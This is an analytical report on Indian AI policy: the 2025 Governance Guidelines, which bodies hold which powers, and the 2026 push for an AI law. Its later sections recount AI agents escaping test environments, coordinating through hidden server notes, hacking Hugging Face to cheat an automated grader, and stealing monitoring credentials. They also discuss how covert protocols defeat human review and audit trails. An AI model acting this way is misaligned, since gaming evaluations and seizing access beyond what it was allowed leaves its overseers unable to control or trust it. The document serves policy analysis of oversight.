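# How India's security and technology establishment reasons about advanced AI risk

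## Who shapes Indian AI policy, and what they mean by risk

Ministries, security offices, regulators and state laboratories all make India's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), with no single authority in charge. Together with the policy institutes around them, some of whose senior people have held high office, they form the country's security and technology establishment. Its members broadly agree that AI matters to India's growth and standing, but they agree much less about its dangers. Some worry mainly about fraud and biased decisions, others about reliance on American chips and models, and a smaller number about AI that could help kill people on a large scale or escape human control. Which of these worries becomes policy depends a good deal on who holds which post.

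### Ministries, regulators and security offices

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which ordinarily handles the electronics industry, online services and internet law, leads on AI policy. In July 2025 it appointed the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines), the national framework it published on 5 November that year, according to an explainer from the government's press office (PIB, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2026). MeitY also runs the IndiaAI Mission, a programme dating from 2024 that pays for computing power, datasets, Indian models, training and safety work. The Mission decides who gets subsidised computing time and research money, but it does not regulate anyone.

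Since April 2026 MeitY has also chaired the body meant to coordinate the rest of the government on AI. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), an order dated 13 April, lists ten members. The IT minister chairs the group, a junior minister from the same ministry is deputy, and the ministry's top civil servant convenes the meetings. The others are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog (the government's policy institute), the heads of the departments for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology, and one representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The defence, home and foreign ministries are not members.

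Three of the order's nine tasks deal with jobs and the labour market, and one is to study the emerging risks of AI, regulatory gaps and possible changes to the law. None of the nine mentions national security. *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, published on the government information portal Vikaspedia, traces the group partly to the Economic Survey, which called for an authority that could fit the spread of AI to labour-market conditions. This partly explains the emphasis on jobs. The order is an office memorandum issued by the executive. The group can coordinate ministries and issue guidelines, but it has no statutory basis.

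AIGEG's expert advice also comes through MeitY. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) announced an advisory committee on 18 April, with members from universities, industry and digital policy. Digital Watch's *India forms expert committee to support AI governance framework* notes that MeitY's Secretary chairs the committee. The Secretary also convenes AIGEG.

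The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the government on science and technology but does not control a regulator. NITI Aayog writes strategies, and its influence comes from its members' seniority. In July 2024, the prime minister was its chairperson and the defence and home ministers were ex officio members (Cabinet Secretariat, 2024).

Indian law divides responsibility for cybersecurity more clearly than it does for AI. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) (Three Hundred and Seventy Seventh Amendment)* (2024) changed the rules that allot work among ministries. It gave the telecommunications department the security of telecom networks, the home ministry cyber crime, and MeitY the cybersecurity duties in India's main internet statute. The National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS) got "overall coordination and strategic direction". The NSCS is part of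 the Prime Minister's Office, and ThePrint reported at the time that the National Security Adviser, Ajit Doval, was its secretary. The amendment has no entry for AI. The NSCS therefore has a clear claim to an AI danger that takes the form of a cyberattack. For other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, it has its general national-security brief and one seat on MeitY's group.

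The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of MeitY, collects incident reports, issues warnings, and since April 2022 has required organisations to report a cyber incident within six hours of detecting it. Bharadwaj (2025), in *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025*, points out that CERT-In cannot investigate or enforce; the home ministry does that. The National Technical Research Organisation, a signals-intelligence agency under the National Security Adviser, has its own centre for protecting critical infrastructure. If someone attacked an important telecom network, at least four bodies would have a claim to handle the response, and Bharadwaj found no explicit framework for how they would work together. The response to an attack by an AI system would face the same problem.

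The government has considered a remedy that would again strengthen MeitY. *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) reported in July that officials wanted a single command centre under the ministry for cyber threats from advanced AI. The centre would draw its powers from a new AI law, which the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had publicly called for on 11 June (IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

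The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has binding powers in a narrower field, the supervision of banks, but its influence on AI policy has spread well beyond banking. Mondaq's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* shows that MeitY's committee took the Guidelines' seven principles from a framework the Reserve Bank published in August 2025 and adapted them for every sector.

The foreign and defence ministries act mainly outside this structure. The foreign ministry has had a Cyber Diplomacy Division since 2017 and, since 2020, a division that coordinates India's positions on new strategic technologies in international forums. Yet the April order assigns a group that does not include the ministry to develop India's position on AI governance. The defence ministry controls what the armed forces buy, and its research arm, the Defence Research and Development Organisation, has its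 own AI laboratory. Before India had a civilian AI strategy, *India and the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Vempati 2016) described that laboratory as already developing decision aids from a large store of battlefield-tactics data.

### The policy institutes

Serving officials rarely explain in public how they reason about advanced AI. Retired officials and researchers do, and a handful of institutes publish much of what they write.

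The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA) has the closest financial and legal ties to the state. The defence ministry funds it, though MP-IDSA says it functions autonomously. The Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary, the top civil servants in their ministries, sit on its Executive Council because of their posts, according to MP-IDSA's *RTI Information* (2026), a disclosure under the right-to-information law. The institute also trains civilian and military officers.

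NatStrat, a newer centre in Delhi, is linked to the state through its convenor, Pankaj Saran, a former diplomat who was Deputy National Security Adviser from 2018 to 2021. NatStrat's page *Pankaj Saran* lists him as a member of the National Security Advisory Board. NatStrat's *About Us* page presents the centre as independent and not-for-profit, and names no funder. Saran also wrote the foreword to *India's AI Gambit*, a January 2026 study of extreme AI risk by Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) of the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai.

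Carnegie India is the New Delhi centre of the American Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which is funded by its endowment and by grants from foundations, governments and companies. Carnegie India has held its Global Technology Summit jointly with the foreign ministry. The Observer Research Foundation, also in New Delhi, began in 1990 with money from Reliance Industries, the Ambani family's conglomerate, and has since added other donors. It runs the annual Raisina Dialogue with the foreign ministry. The Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru teaches public policy and relies on donations and course fees.

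Papers from these institutes do not represent the government's position, and often do not represent the institute's either. Carnegie India prints a disclaimer to that effect under its essays. The papers also disagree widely. In the Carnegie India essay *India's AI Strategy*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) wrote that countries of the Global South did not want "the developed world's obsession with 'existential risk'" to hold up their progress. Two years later, Waslekar and colleagues wanted India's National Security Council to simulate attacks with AI-enabled bioweapons. The two texts show the range of opinion that people near the government can voice without embarrassment.

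### The vocabulary of risk

Some of the disagreement arises because Indian authors use the same words for dangers of very different sizes. The definitions below make it possible to compare their views.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks | One system does the work of a tax lawyer, a chemist and a schoolteacher as well as trained people do. |
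| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field | One system outclasses the best physicists, generals and negotiators, each at their own work. |
| Frontier model | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time | Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a frontier model in mid-2026. |
| Catastrophic risk | The chance of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse of AI or its own behaviour | A terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen and releases it in a crowded city. |
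| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system | An AI agent copies itself to outside computers and keeps working after its operators order it to stop. |
| Operational risk | Everyday harm from AI in use | A swindler clones a daughter's voice and talks her parents out of their savings. |
| Dependency | Reliance on foreign chips, cloud services and models that gives their owners power over India | Indian agencies tried Anthropic's newest models briefly in 2026, until US restrictions cut off foreign users. |

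AGI is the hardest of these terms to pin down. NITI Aayog's 2018 *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* required only that "general AI" handle a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments. Aryan describes Claude Mythos as able to perform several tasks without separate training for each, which comes close to meeting that low standard. The definition "matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks" is much more demanding. The 2018 text's definition of superintelligence, by contrast, is too strict. It defines the term as general and "strong" AI that has surpassed human intelligence, "if it ever does", and by strong AI it means a machine with a conscious mind. A system could be dangerous to a state without being conscious, so this definition makes the danger seem more distant than it needs to.

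The government also uses the term "loss of control". PIB lists it among the risks that the Guidelines recognise, alongside misinformation, bias, market concentration and threats to critical infrastructure. The proposed remedy is human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. This is better suited to an automated system in a bank or power grid that acts before anyone has checked it than to a system that resists being switched off.

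Ministers shorten the list when they summarise it. According to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament in December 2025 that the risks of AI included bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. All of these are operational risks. Prasada offered them as examples, so the omission of anything larger proves little by itself, but they suggest which risks came to mind first.

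Waslekar and colleagues argue that investors in the United States and China fear the loss of human sovereignty, while Indian policymakers fear the loss of national sovereignty. This contrast is too simple, since many American investors fear neither, but it helps explain why dependency and catastrophic risk so often compete for attention in Delhi.

### "AI for All": the 2018 starting point

In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister told NITI Aayog to establish a national AI programme. The institute's strategy, a discussion paper that deliberately left out costs and execution, became known by its slogan, "AI for All". It treats AI as a means of development. NITI Aayog chose five fields on economic grounds: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. It argued that farming, for instance, needed many kinds of technology at once and coordination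 among many parties, which private firms could not manage efficiently alone, so the state had to step in. India would then serve as a "garage" for other developing countries, which could adopt what had worked there.

The risks the paper covers are those of a development programme: privacy, consent, biased data, and the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms. It discusses security alongside privacy and the anonymisation of data, and its contents list has no chapter on defence. The acknowledgements list Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, Accenture, the software industry association NASSCOM and several researchers, but no military or intelligence body.

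In 2016 Vempati urged India to treat AI as a critical element of its national security strategy, largely because China was moving fast. The same paper recommended using AI for skills, manufacturing and public services. NITI Aayog's later strategy has much in common with this economic advice, but India did not take up the security advice until afterward.

The strategy showed little concern about relying on foreign technology. It acknowledged that India was some way from producing pioneering AI of its own and proposed to exploit the "late-movers' advantage" by adapting what others had invented. This approach would save money and may well have been right for crop advice or reading X-rays, but it made the plan depend on access to other countries' technology. Vempati had already noted that most of the cloud computing behind AI ran on servers outside India, where the government had little direct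 control over the algorithms that handled Indian data.

NITI Aayog produced the strategy, but funding and administration later moved to MeitY, which adopted the same outlook. PIB was still calling India's approach "AI for All" in February 2026.

### What counts as evidence

Outsiders can judge an establishment's reasoning from its texts, its budgets, its votes and its conduct after something has gone wrong. Texts are plentiful and easy to produce. In October 2026 India told the United Nations that it was developing safeguards for the military use of AI, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). That statement is good evidence of how India wants other governments to see it, but weak evidence of what an Indian commander may do. An order such as the one of 13 April is stronger evidence because it assigns seats and duties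 that ministries compete for. Bharadwaj mentions reports that the home ministry once tried to take CERT-In from MeitY.

Budgets are better evidence of India's priorities than the preambles to policy documents, because money spent on testing models cannot be spent on chips. A vote at the United Nations requires less spending, but it puts India on record as siding with some countries against others.

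What officials do after an incident is the hardest kind of evidence to stage, and 2026 provided some. The United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, giving Indian officials a concrete case of dependency. On 9 November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay of a paper that Vaishnaw had promised on 8 October to release within a month. The November plan responds to dependency, while the December delay looks more like a reaction to what the models can do, since it came amid worldwide concern over AI and encryption. This evidence calls for some caution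 because the November plan was still only a possibility and Aryan's description of the command centre relied on unnamed officials.

Officials would be most likely to discuss the gravest dangers in the part of the state that keeps its work secret. In July 2019, a task force with members from fourteen ministries and agencies began work on a replacement for the 2013 cybersecurity policy. It submitted a draft strategy, but the government had still not released it by September 2025, according to Bharadwaj. The National Technical Research Organisation discloses little about its cyber operations. When such bodies are silent about AI that escapes control, outsiders cannot tell whether they have studied the matter in secret or were never asked to study it.

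## The official guidelines and the plan for an AI law

The Guidelines contain most of what the Indian government has said publicly about AI risk. The committee that wrote them concluded in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law. Within a year the IT minister was calling for one, and by 6 December 2026 his ministry was about a month late with a paper explaining the law's purpose.

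### The 2024 advisory and the first draft

India's first attempt to control the release of AI models was much stricter than anything in the Guidelines and lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still under test. Startups objected loudly, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label such models instead. The ministry was worried about unlawful content, bias and the integrity of elections, with a general election weeks away, and neither version included a measure of how dangerous a model was. Even so, the first advisory is the closest India has come to requiring official approval before release, and the reaction to it probably made later drafters wary of licensing.

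A slower process had been under way since 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, according to an annex to the full text of the Guidelines, which PIB hosts. A sub-committee of that group wrote a draft report, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025 and which drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a second committee to review them and write the final text. Its chairman, Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had also sat on the sub-committee.

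LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) described the final text as "a significantly changed revision" of the draft. The final text kept the draft's proposals for a coordinating body and a database of AI incidents, but replaced its eight principles with the seven adapted from the Reserve Bank's framework.

The second committee had eleven members. They included officials from MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission and the telecommunications department, as well as a technology lawyer, a Microsoft researcher who advised the Mission, and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a software industry think tank. None came from the home ministry, the defence ministry or the National Security Council Secretariat. The members were better placed to judge what regulation would cost Indian startups than what a hostile state or a terrorist group might do with a strong model.

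### The Guidelines, step by step

The committee started from seven principles, which it called sutras, after the Sanskrit word for a short rule. They are trust, "People First", "Innovation over Restraint", fairness and equity, accountability, "Understandable by Design", and safety, resilience and sustainability, which count as one. Most governments could agree to most of these, but the third favours innovation over caution: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

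Read strictly, this applies only when two courses of action carry the same risk, and in that case few people would choose restraint anyway. But with new models, nobody knows beforehand whether other things are equal, and the committee's advice to regulators tends to favour release when there is doubt. The committee says they should give priority to harm that is "real and present" or that threatens life, livelihood or well-being, and should avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". A determined regulator could stretch "a threat to life" to cover a catastrophe that has not happened yet, but the rest of the text gives little encouragement to do so.

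The committee then sorted the dangers of AI into six categories.

| Category | Examples in the text | Main remedy in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, hostile inputs in critical infrastructure | Existing criminal and internet law; standards for tracing AI-made content |
| Bias and discrimination | A hiring decision that rests on inaccurate data | Audits; existing anti-discrimination law |
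| Transparency failures | Use of personal data without consent | Disclosure; the data protection law |
| Systemic risks | Disrupted supply through market concentration, geopolitical instability or new regulation | Nothing specific, though the chapter on infrastructure backs Indian computing power and models |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | Human checks, circuit breakers, monitoring, audit trails |
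| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons | Sharing of classified reports on incidents |

The committee does not rank the categories by severity or likelihood, so a careless hiring tool appears alongside an attack on the power grid. The categories omit biological and chemical weapons, although the committee's introduction compares AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology as technologies that can serve good or bad ends. Dependency falls under the fourth category. When the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in 2026, Indian agencies suffered the kind of geopolitical disruption the committee had described.

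The committee cited a single source for this list, a 2024 paper by Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu of Carnegie India. Mohanty was a member of the committee. In another essay, he and Sahu had complained of the developed world's "obsession" with existential risk. He was one of eleven people named on the text and did not decide it alone, and the list does include loss of control, but his presence makes it less surprising that the larger dangers get so little space.

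The committee left the ranking of risks to a future India-specific framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". This approach suits deepfakes, where the police can count cases, better than rare and very large harms, because a country may have no evidence of those until the first one happens. The committee partly recognized this difficulty and recommended foresight research, scenario planning and simulation exercises, but its action plan lists horizon-scanning and scenario planning as long-term measures.

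The evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents, which would draw on local databases kept in a common format by regulators and other authorised bodies. Companies would report their own incidents in confidence, without the threat of penalties. The national database would also hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation. The police could work with the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research partners under the IndiaAI Mission, to apply the findings to telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

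The document contains two definitions of an incident. The main text follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in defining it as an event that leads to a specific harm, such as an injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The glossary's definition is broader and includes cases where a system behaves unpredictably and only "potentially" causes harm. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) breaks out of its test environment, and its operators catch it before it damages anything. This would be an incident only under the glossary's definition. If the database used the main text's definition, it would leave out such near misses, which give early warning of a loss of control.

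Companies would reduce risk voluntarily while the evidence accumulated. They could adopt codes of practice and technical standards, certify their own systems, and publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In return, the government could offer public certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are trial schemes with some legal immunity. The committee also wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of systems. One example is consent-based sharing of training data. The committee relied on companies' concern for their reputations, scrutiny from competitors and civil society, and hearings before regulators and parliamentary bodies to put pressure on companies. It expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured, and suggested that MeitY might publish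 a schedule for compliance in the next 9 to 12 months, a period that ended in November 2026.

If harm happened anyway, a company's liability would depend on its role, how much risk it could have foreseen and how much care it took. A developer that had tested its model and warned its customers would be less liable than one that had done neither, even for the same injury. The committee noted the Reserve Bank panel's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time lapses, but added that the rule of law was paramount. As Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning* points out, the Guidelines create no new penalties or offences, so this approach to liability is advice on how to apply and amend existing law. Liability is also a weak protection against catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage.

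The committee found that a separate AI law was "not needed" at "this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". It argued that existing statutes already covered most harms, such as impersonation by deepfake, under criminal and internet law, and false claims about what an AI product can do, under consumer law. It also saw gaps. An AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which Indian law forbids because parents have used the information to abort girls. The main internet statute, from 2000, gives immunity to platforms that only carry other people's content, which fits poorly with a system that writes its own. The committee proposed amendments for such cases, and its long-term plan included new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities". An AI law in 2026 would therefore bring forward a step the committee had foreseen.

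Officials presented the finding with less nuance. In the launch release from MeitY (2025), the ministry's Secretary, S. Krishnan, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible". The government repeated the point in the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025. Lokmat Times reported that the junior IT minister also assured the house that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. But the Guidelines cannot forbid such deployment, because a company that ignores them breaks no law unless an existing statute applies.

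When another body was already working on an issue, the committee waited for its results. It left the use of copyrighted works in AI training to a panel that the department for industry had set up in April 2025. That panel finished a first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. On 4 October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the second paper did not yet exist.

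The committee proposed a coordinating group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, with members including the home and foreign ministries and the main regulators. MeitY created a group in April 2026 with its own minister as chair, but left out those ministries and regulators. It added the National Security Council Secretariat, which the committee had not suggested.

### Loss of control in 265 words

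The committee discussed loss of control in three passages of a 63-page document, on pages 23, 25 and 30. The passages total about 265 words.

The most striking passage is on page 23, in a discussion of foresight. The committee observed that AI agents were beginning to act on their own initiative and work in groups. It warned that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that worsen security problems, spread disinformation and "cause disruptive loss of control". The warning is unusually specific for an official document of 2025, and it concerns the behaviour of AI systems themselves, whereas most of the Guidelines concern misuse by people. The committee uses "loss of control" in roughly the same sense as AI safety researchers.

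Page 25 only lists the risk. Page 30 gives the remedies, using a looser meaning. The committee wrote that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict, and it proposed three kinds of safeguard. People should check a system at critical decision points, "where appropriate", so they can review or override its output before it does harm. Where a system acts too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, its operators should consider circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits. Critical sectors should also have regular monitoring and testing, audit trails (records of what a system did) and rules for reporting problems.

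These safeguards are good practice for a system that makes mistakes. A circuit breaker on a stock exchange halts trading when prices move too far, and it works because the exchange can measure the price and the trading program cannot reach the switch. A general-purpose agent that writes code and sends messages has no comparable single number to measure. The safeguards help even less against the danger described on page 23, although that passage refers the reader to page 30 for the details. If agents coordinate through covert protocols, a human reviewer sees outputs that look harmless, and the audit trail preserves messages whose meaning nobody has noticed.

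On page 30, the committee cited only one work, a July 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, on emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents. So the drafters knew that other people were planning for such emergencies, but their own text has no emergency plan.

Elsewhere in the document, a ten-point overview on pages 9 to 11 lists malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security, but leaves out loss of control, and the action plan has no item on it. The recommendation at the end of the chapter is firmer because it would "require" human oversight and other safeguards, especially in critical infrastructure. PIB used the word "mandating" instead when it summarised the recommendations in February 2026. Neither text gives anyone the power to impose the requirement.

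The guidelines lack three tools common in discussions of frontier models. The first is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra duties begin, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The second is a duty to test a model before release. The IndiaAI Safety Institute may evaluate systems, but developers don't have to submit them. The third is a power to stop or recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Under the "People First" principle, humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible", but the committee did not name an official who could exercise that control on the public's behalf.

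The full text of the Guidelines does not contain the words "catastrophic", "irreversible" or "kill switch", although NatStrat has credited it with language about "catastrophic or irreversible consequences" and with kill switches. The nearest equivalent is the circuit breaker that the committee suggested for fast automated systems. NatStrat's account therefore overstates how far the government has gone.

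In its introduction, the committee cites a survey of AI researchers for the idea that AI may outperform people in scientific research, communication and creative work within a decade. It asks what that would mean for governance but does not answer directly. The committee does not mention that the median researcher in the same survey put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from advanced AI at 5 per cent.

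These gaps have a reasonable defence, but it is weaker when the danger lies in the model itself. India had no frontier developer in 2025, and the committee chose to govern the uses of AI through existing regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology. A banking regulator can supervise how a bank uses a model wherever the model was built. But no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model, and a group planning an attack with one does not operate in a regulated sector.

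### From June to December 2026

Vaishnaw called for an AI law on 11 June, and on 3 July Krishnan explained the thinking behind it to reporters at an industry conference on cybersecurity. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, quoted him as saying that rules under existing laws had been adequate for "our initial concerns", including deepfakes and effects on labour. He said newer threats might be different and that "we may need to make a new law", but gave no timetable. He also said that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps after people misused them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Videos had shown e-rickshaws brought to a halt. The episode shows how close the ministry's talk of an AI law was to its worries about foreign software and cybersecurity, although the episode itself had little to do with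 AI.

Over the summer several American laboratories disclosed that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and some of the laboratories' staff issued public warnings. The strongest response from an Indian minister came from outside MeitY, from the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. On 11 September she told a financial technology conference in Mumbai that safeguards had to arrive quickly and keep up with the technology. Business Standard's *FM calls for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid technology evolution* (2026) quotes her as saying that otherwise "the question of AI going rogue is left for society at large to answer", which she called "an unsustainable distribution of risk".

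Sitharaman referred to a researcher who had just resigned from a leading laboratory with a warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) identified the laboratory as Anthropic and said the researcher feared that such systems would kill humans. The minister asked whether there was a case for examining the warning closely or whether people should "simply assume the risk is overstatement". She did not answer the question, but few Indian ministers have asked it in public. Syed (2026), in *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections*, reported that she also spoke of cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections, and that she singled out agentic AI.

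Sitharaman's remedies were on a smaller scale than the danger she had described. She wanted built-in checks, human oversight and circuit breakers, more scrutiny of high-risk uses before and after deployment, and clearer duties for financial, competition, data and cybersecurity regulators. She told company boards not to leave AI to their technology teams, and warned that firms which failed to adopt it might fade away. She spoke as a finance minister would to banks, and AI policy as a whole belongs to MeitY. Scrutiny before deployment goes beyond the Guidelines, but she meant an institution checking an application, and a self-improving model could be dangerous inside the laboratory, before any bank had bought it. She had also raised with the Reserve Bank whether a regulatory approach could deal with emerging AI risks without stifling innovation.

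On 17 September Vaishnaw said that every new technology needs regulation and that regulation is "primarily about user safety". He thought AI was harder to make safe than nuclear technology because it is easier to imagine what safety requires for a physical technology. In making this comparison he acknowledged that the problem was serious, but "user safety" is a narrow description of it, because an engineered pathogen or a failed power grid can also harm people who don't use AI.

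Three days later, the chairman of the Guidelines committee argued in a newspaper that the Guidelines needed reinforcing. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called them "thoughtfully drawn up" but wanted an additional layer of experts to independently measure, monitor and inspect AI systems every day. They proposed independent checks, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting. Tiered access usually limits the strongest models to vetted users. The other two proposals would make voluntary parts of the Guidelines compulsory, replacing self-certification with outside inspection and penalty-free incident reporting with mandatory reporting.

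The column is based on a detailed account of the worst of the summer's incidents, in which agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. During a training run, copies of an unreleased model had found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server. They gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the server crashed. In a later evaluation, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems to learn how an automated grader worked and cheat it more convincingly. Days later, agents got into one of OpenAI's research clusters and obtained the credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI took about two months to understand what had happened, and needed Hugging Face's disclosure to do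 so.

Ravindran and Joshi rejected both of the usual explanations, that the machines "went rogue" and that they merely did what their training rewarded. They asked why a laboratory was running such a swarm in an environment too weak to contain it, and concluded that much of the reason was that investors had paid for the promise of artificial general intelligence. If they are right, better engineering alone will not solve the problem, because the laboratories have a financial reason to press on. This strengthens the case for inspectors who are independent of the laboratories.

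The incident also raises doubts about the safeguards on page 30. Agents leaving notes on a server come close to the covert coordination that Ravindran's committee had warned about. Human review at "critical decision points" would not have caught them, since nobody had thought of the server as such a point, and an audit trail is less useful once agents hold the credentials for the monitoring tool. The column therefore stresses independent experts and compulsory reports, which could bring in people who were not relying on the laboratory's own view of events.

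MeitY took a calmer line the next day. *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), an agency report carried by Business Standard, quoted unnamed ministry sources as saying that India was not working at the frontier, "so there is no reason we should pause any of our research". They said India aimed to build applications and models for its own people, and that the trouble came from frontier models. This is a sound argument about Indian research, because pausing it would not slow American frontier labs. But it leaves open how India should protect itself from foreign models that Indian banks, software firms and criminals can use.

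The same sources said that an AI agent acting beyond its intended task already counts as a cyber incident and must therefore be reported. They added that the ministry was tightening the rules on how soon organisations must report and what they must disclose. That brings the ministry part of the way to Ravindran and Joshi's third proposal without any new law, though how far depends on the wording of the rules. A rule written for cyber incidents covers an agent that breaks into someone else's network more clearly than one that deceives its own operators during a test.

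Vaishnaw gave the first deadline on 8 October, when he said at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report* that MeitY would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called safety "the most important point". He spent most time on deepfakes, a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", and also named cybersecurity, harm to users and psychological disorders. Repeating two positions from the Guidelines, he said that the industry would have to take "the primary responsibility" and that law would need the support of technical measures.

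Vaishnaw sounded more urgent two weeks later, at a conference in Delhi on 23 October. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported him saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation. He did not explain what had changed, and his timeline went from "within a month" to "in the coming weeks". EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) adds that he wanted human oversight across all AI systems and asked the three or four leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He listed banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, but described no duties for any of them.

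Vaishnaw used "threshold" in the everyday sense that things had gone far enough, not in the sense of the capability thresholds missing from the Guidelines. He gave no reason for his announcement, but *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (roughly "A law to control AI?"), published in the Telugu daily Andhra Jyothy in 2026, linked it to worldwide concern about models that secretly break the limits placed on them. The newspaper's interpretation fits the timing, since the summer's incidents fell between Krishnan's tentative remarks in July and Vaishnaw's firm ones in October.

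The paper did not appear that month. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that it was still delayed and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason. The explanation is plausible, because a paper drafted in October would have looked dated by December. It is also convenient for a ministry that has missed its own deadline, and the overdue copyright paper shows that Indian AI policy can run late for other reasons.

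### Which harms the law would cover

There is no consultation paper, so the only evidence of the law's purpose is what officials have said, and they disagree. Krishnan counted deepfakes among the problems that existing law had already handled, whereas Vaishnaw put them near the centre of the proposed regulation. If Krishnan was right, deepfakes are one of the weaker reasons for passing a law. In February 2026 the government had already amended the IT rules, without a new statute, to make platforms remove AI-generated content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it.

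Cybersecurity is a better candidate. Both men mention it, and it is the field in which officials have discussed creating a new body, a single command centre for AI-related cyber threats that would get its powers from the law. Psychological harm is the newest item on Vaishnaw's list, and the closest the Guidelines come to it is their discussion of children and recommendation engines. All these harms fall on people or organisations that use AI, or on those whom other users deceive or attack. A law that dealt with them would be worth having, and it would mostly cover operational risk.

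The timing and the reason for the delay are grounds for expecting something broader. Advances in frontier models would hardly be a reason to hold back a paper only about deepfakes and distressed users, so citing them suggests that someone in MeitY thinks the law should deal with what the strongest models can do. Such a law would require the government to abandon a basic choice in the Guidelines, which is to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. The government would also have to impose duties on American and Chinese developers, whose main reason to comply would be access to the Indian market.

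A narrower law still looks more likely. Voters recognise the harms that Vaishnaw named in October, and his ministry has experience regulating platforms but almost none examining models. The law could well include tighter rules on reporting incidents, since officials said in September that they were already working on them. In the reports of his October speeches, Vaishnaw did not mention capability thresholds, compulsory tests before release or a power to withdraw a model from use.

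## The IndiaAI Safety Institute

If India required companies to test their models before release, the IndiaAI Safety Institute would be the obvious candidate to run the tests or at least check them. Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025. Britain had created the first state institute of this kind after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which dealt with the risks of frontier models. India's version is a much looser arrangement, and officials sometimes describe it as a working body and sometimes as one still to come.

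### A hub in the ministry, cells outside it

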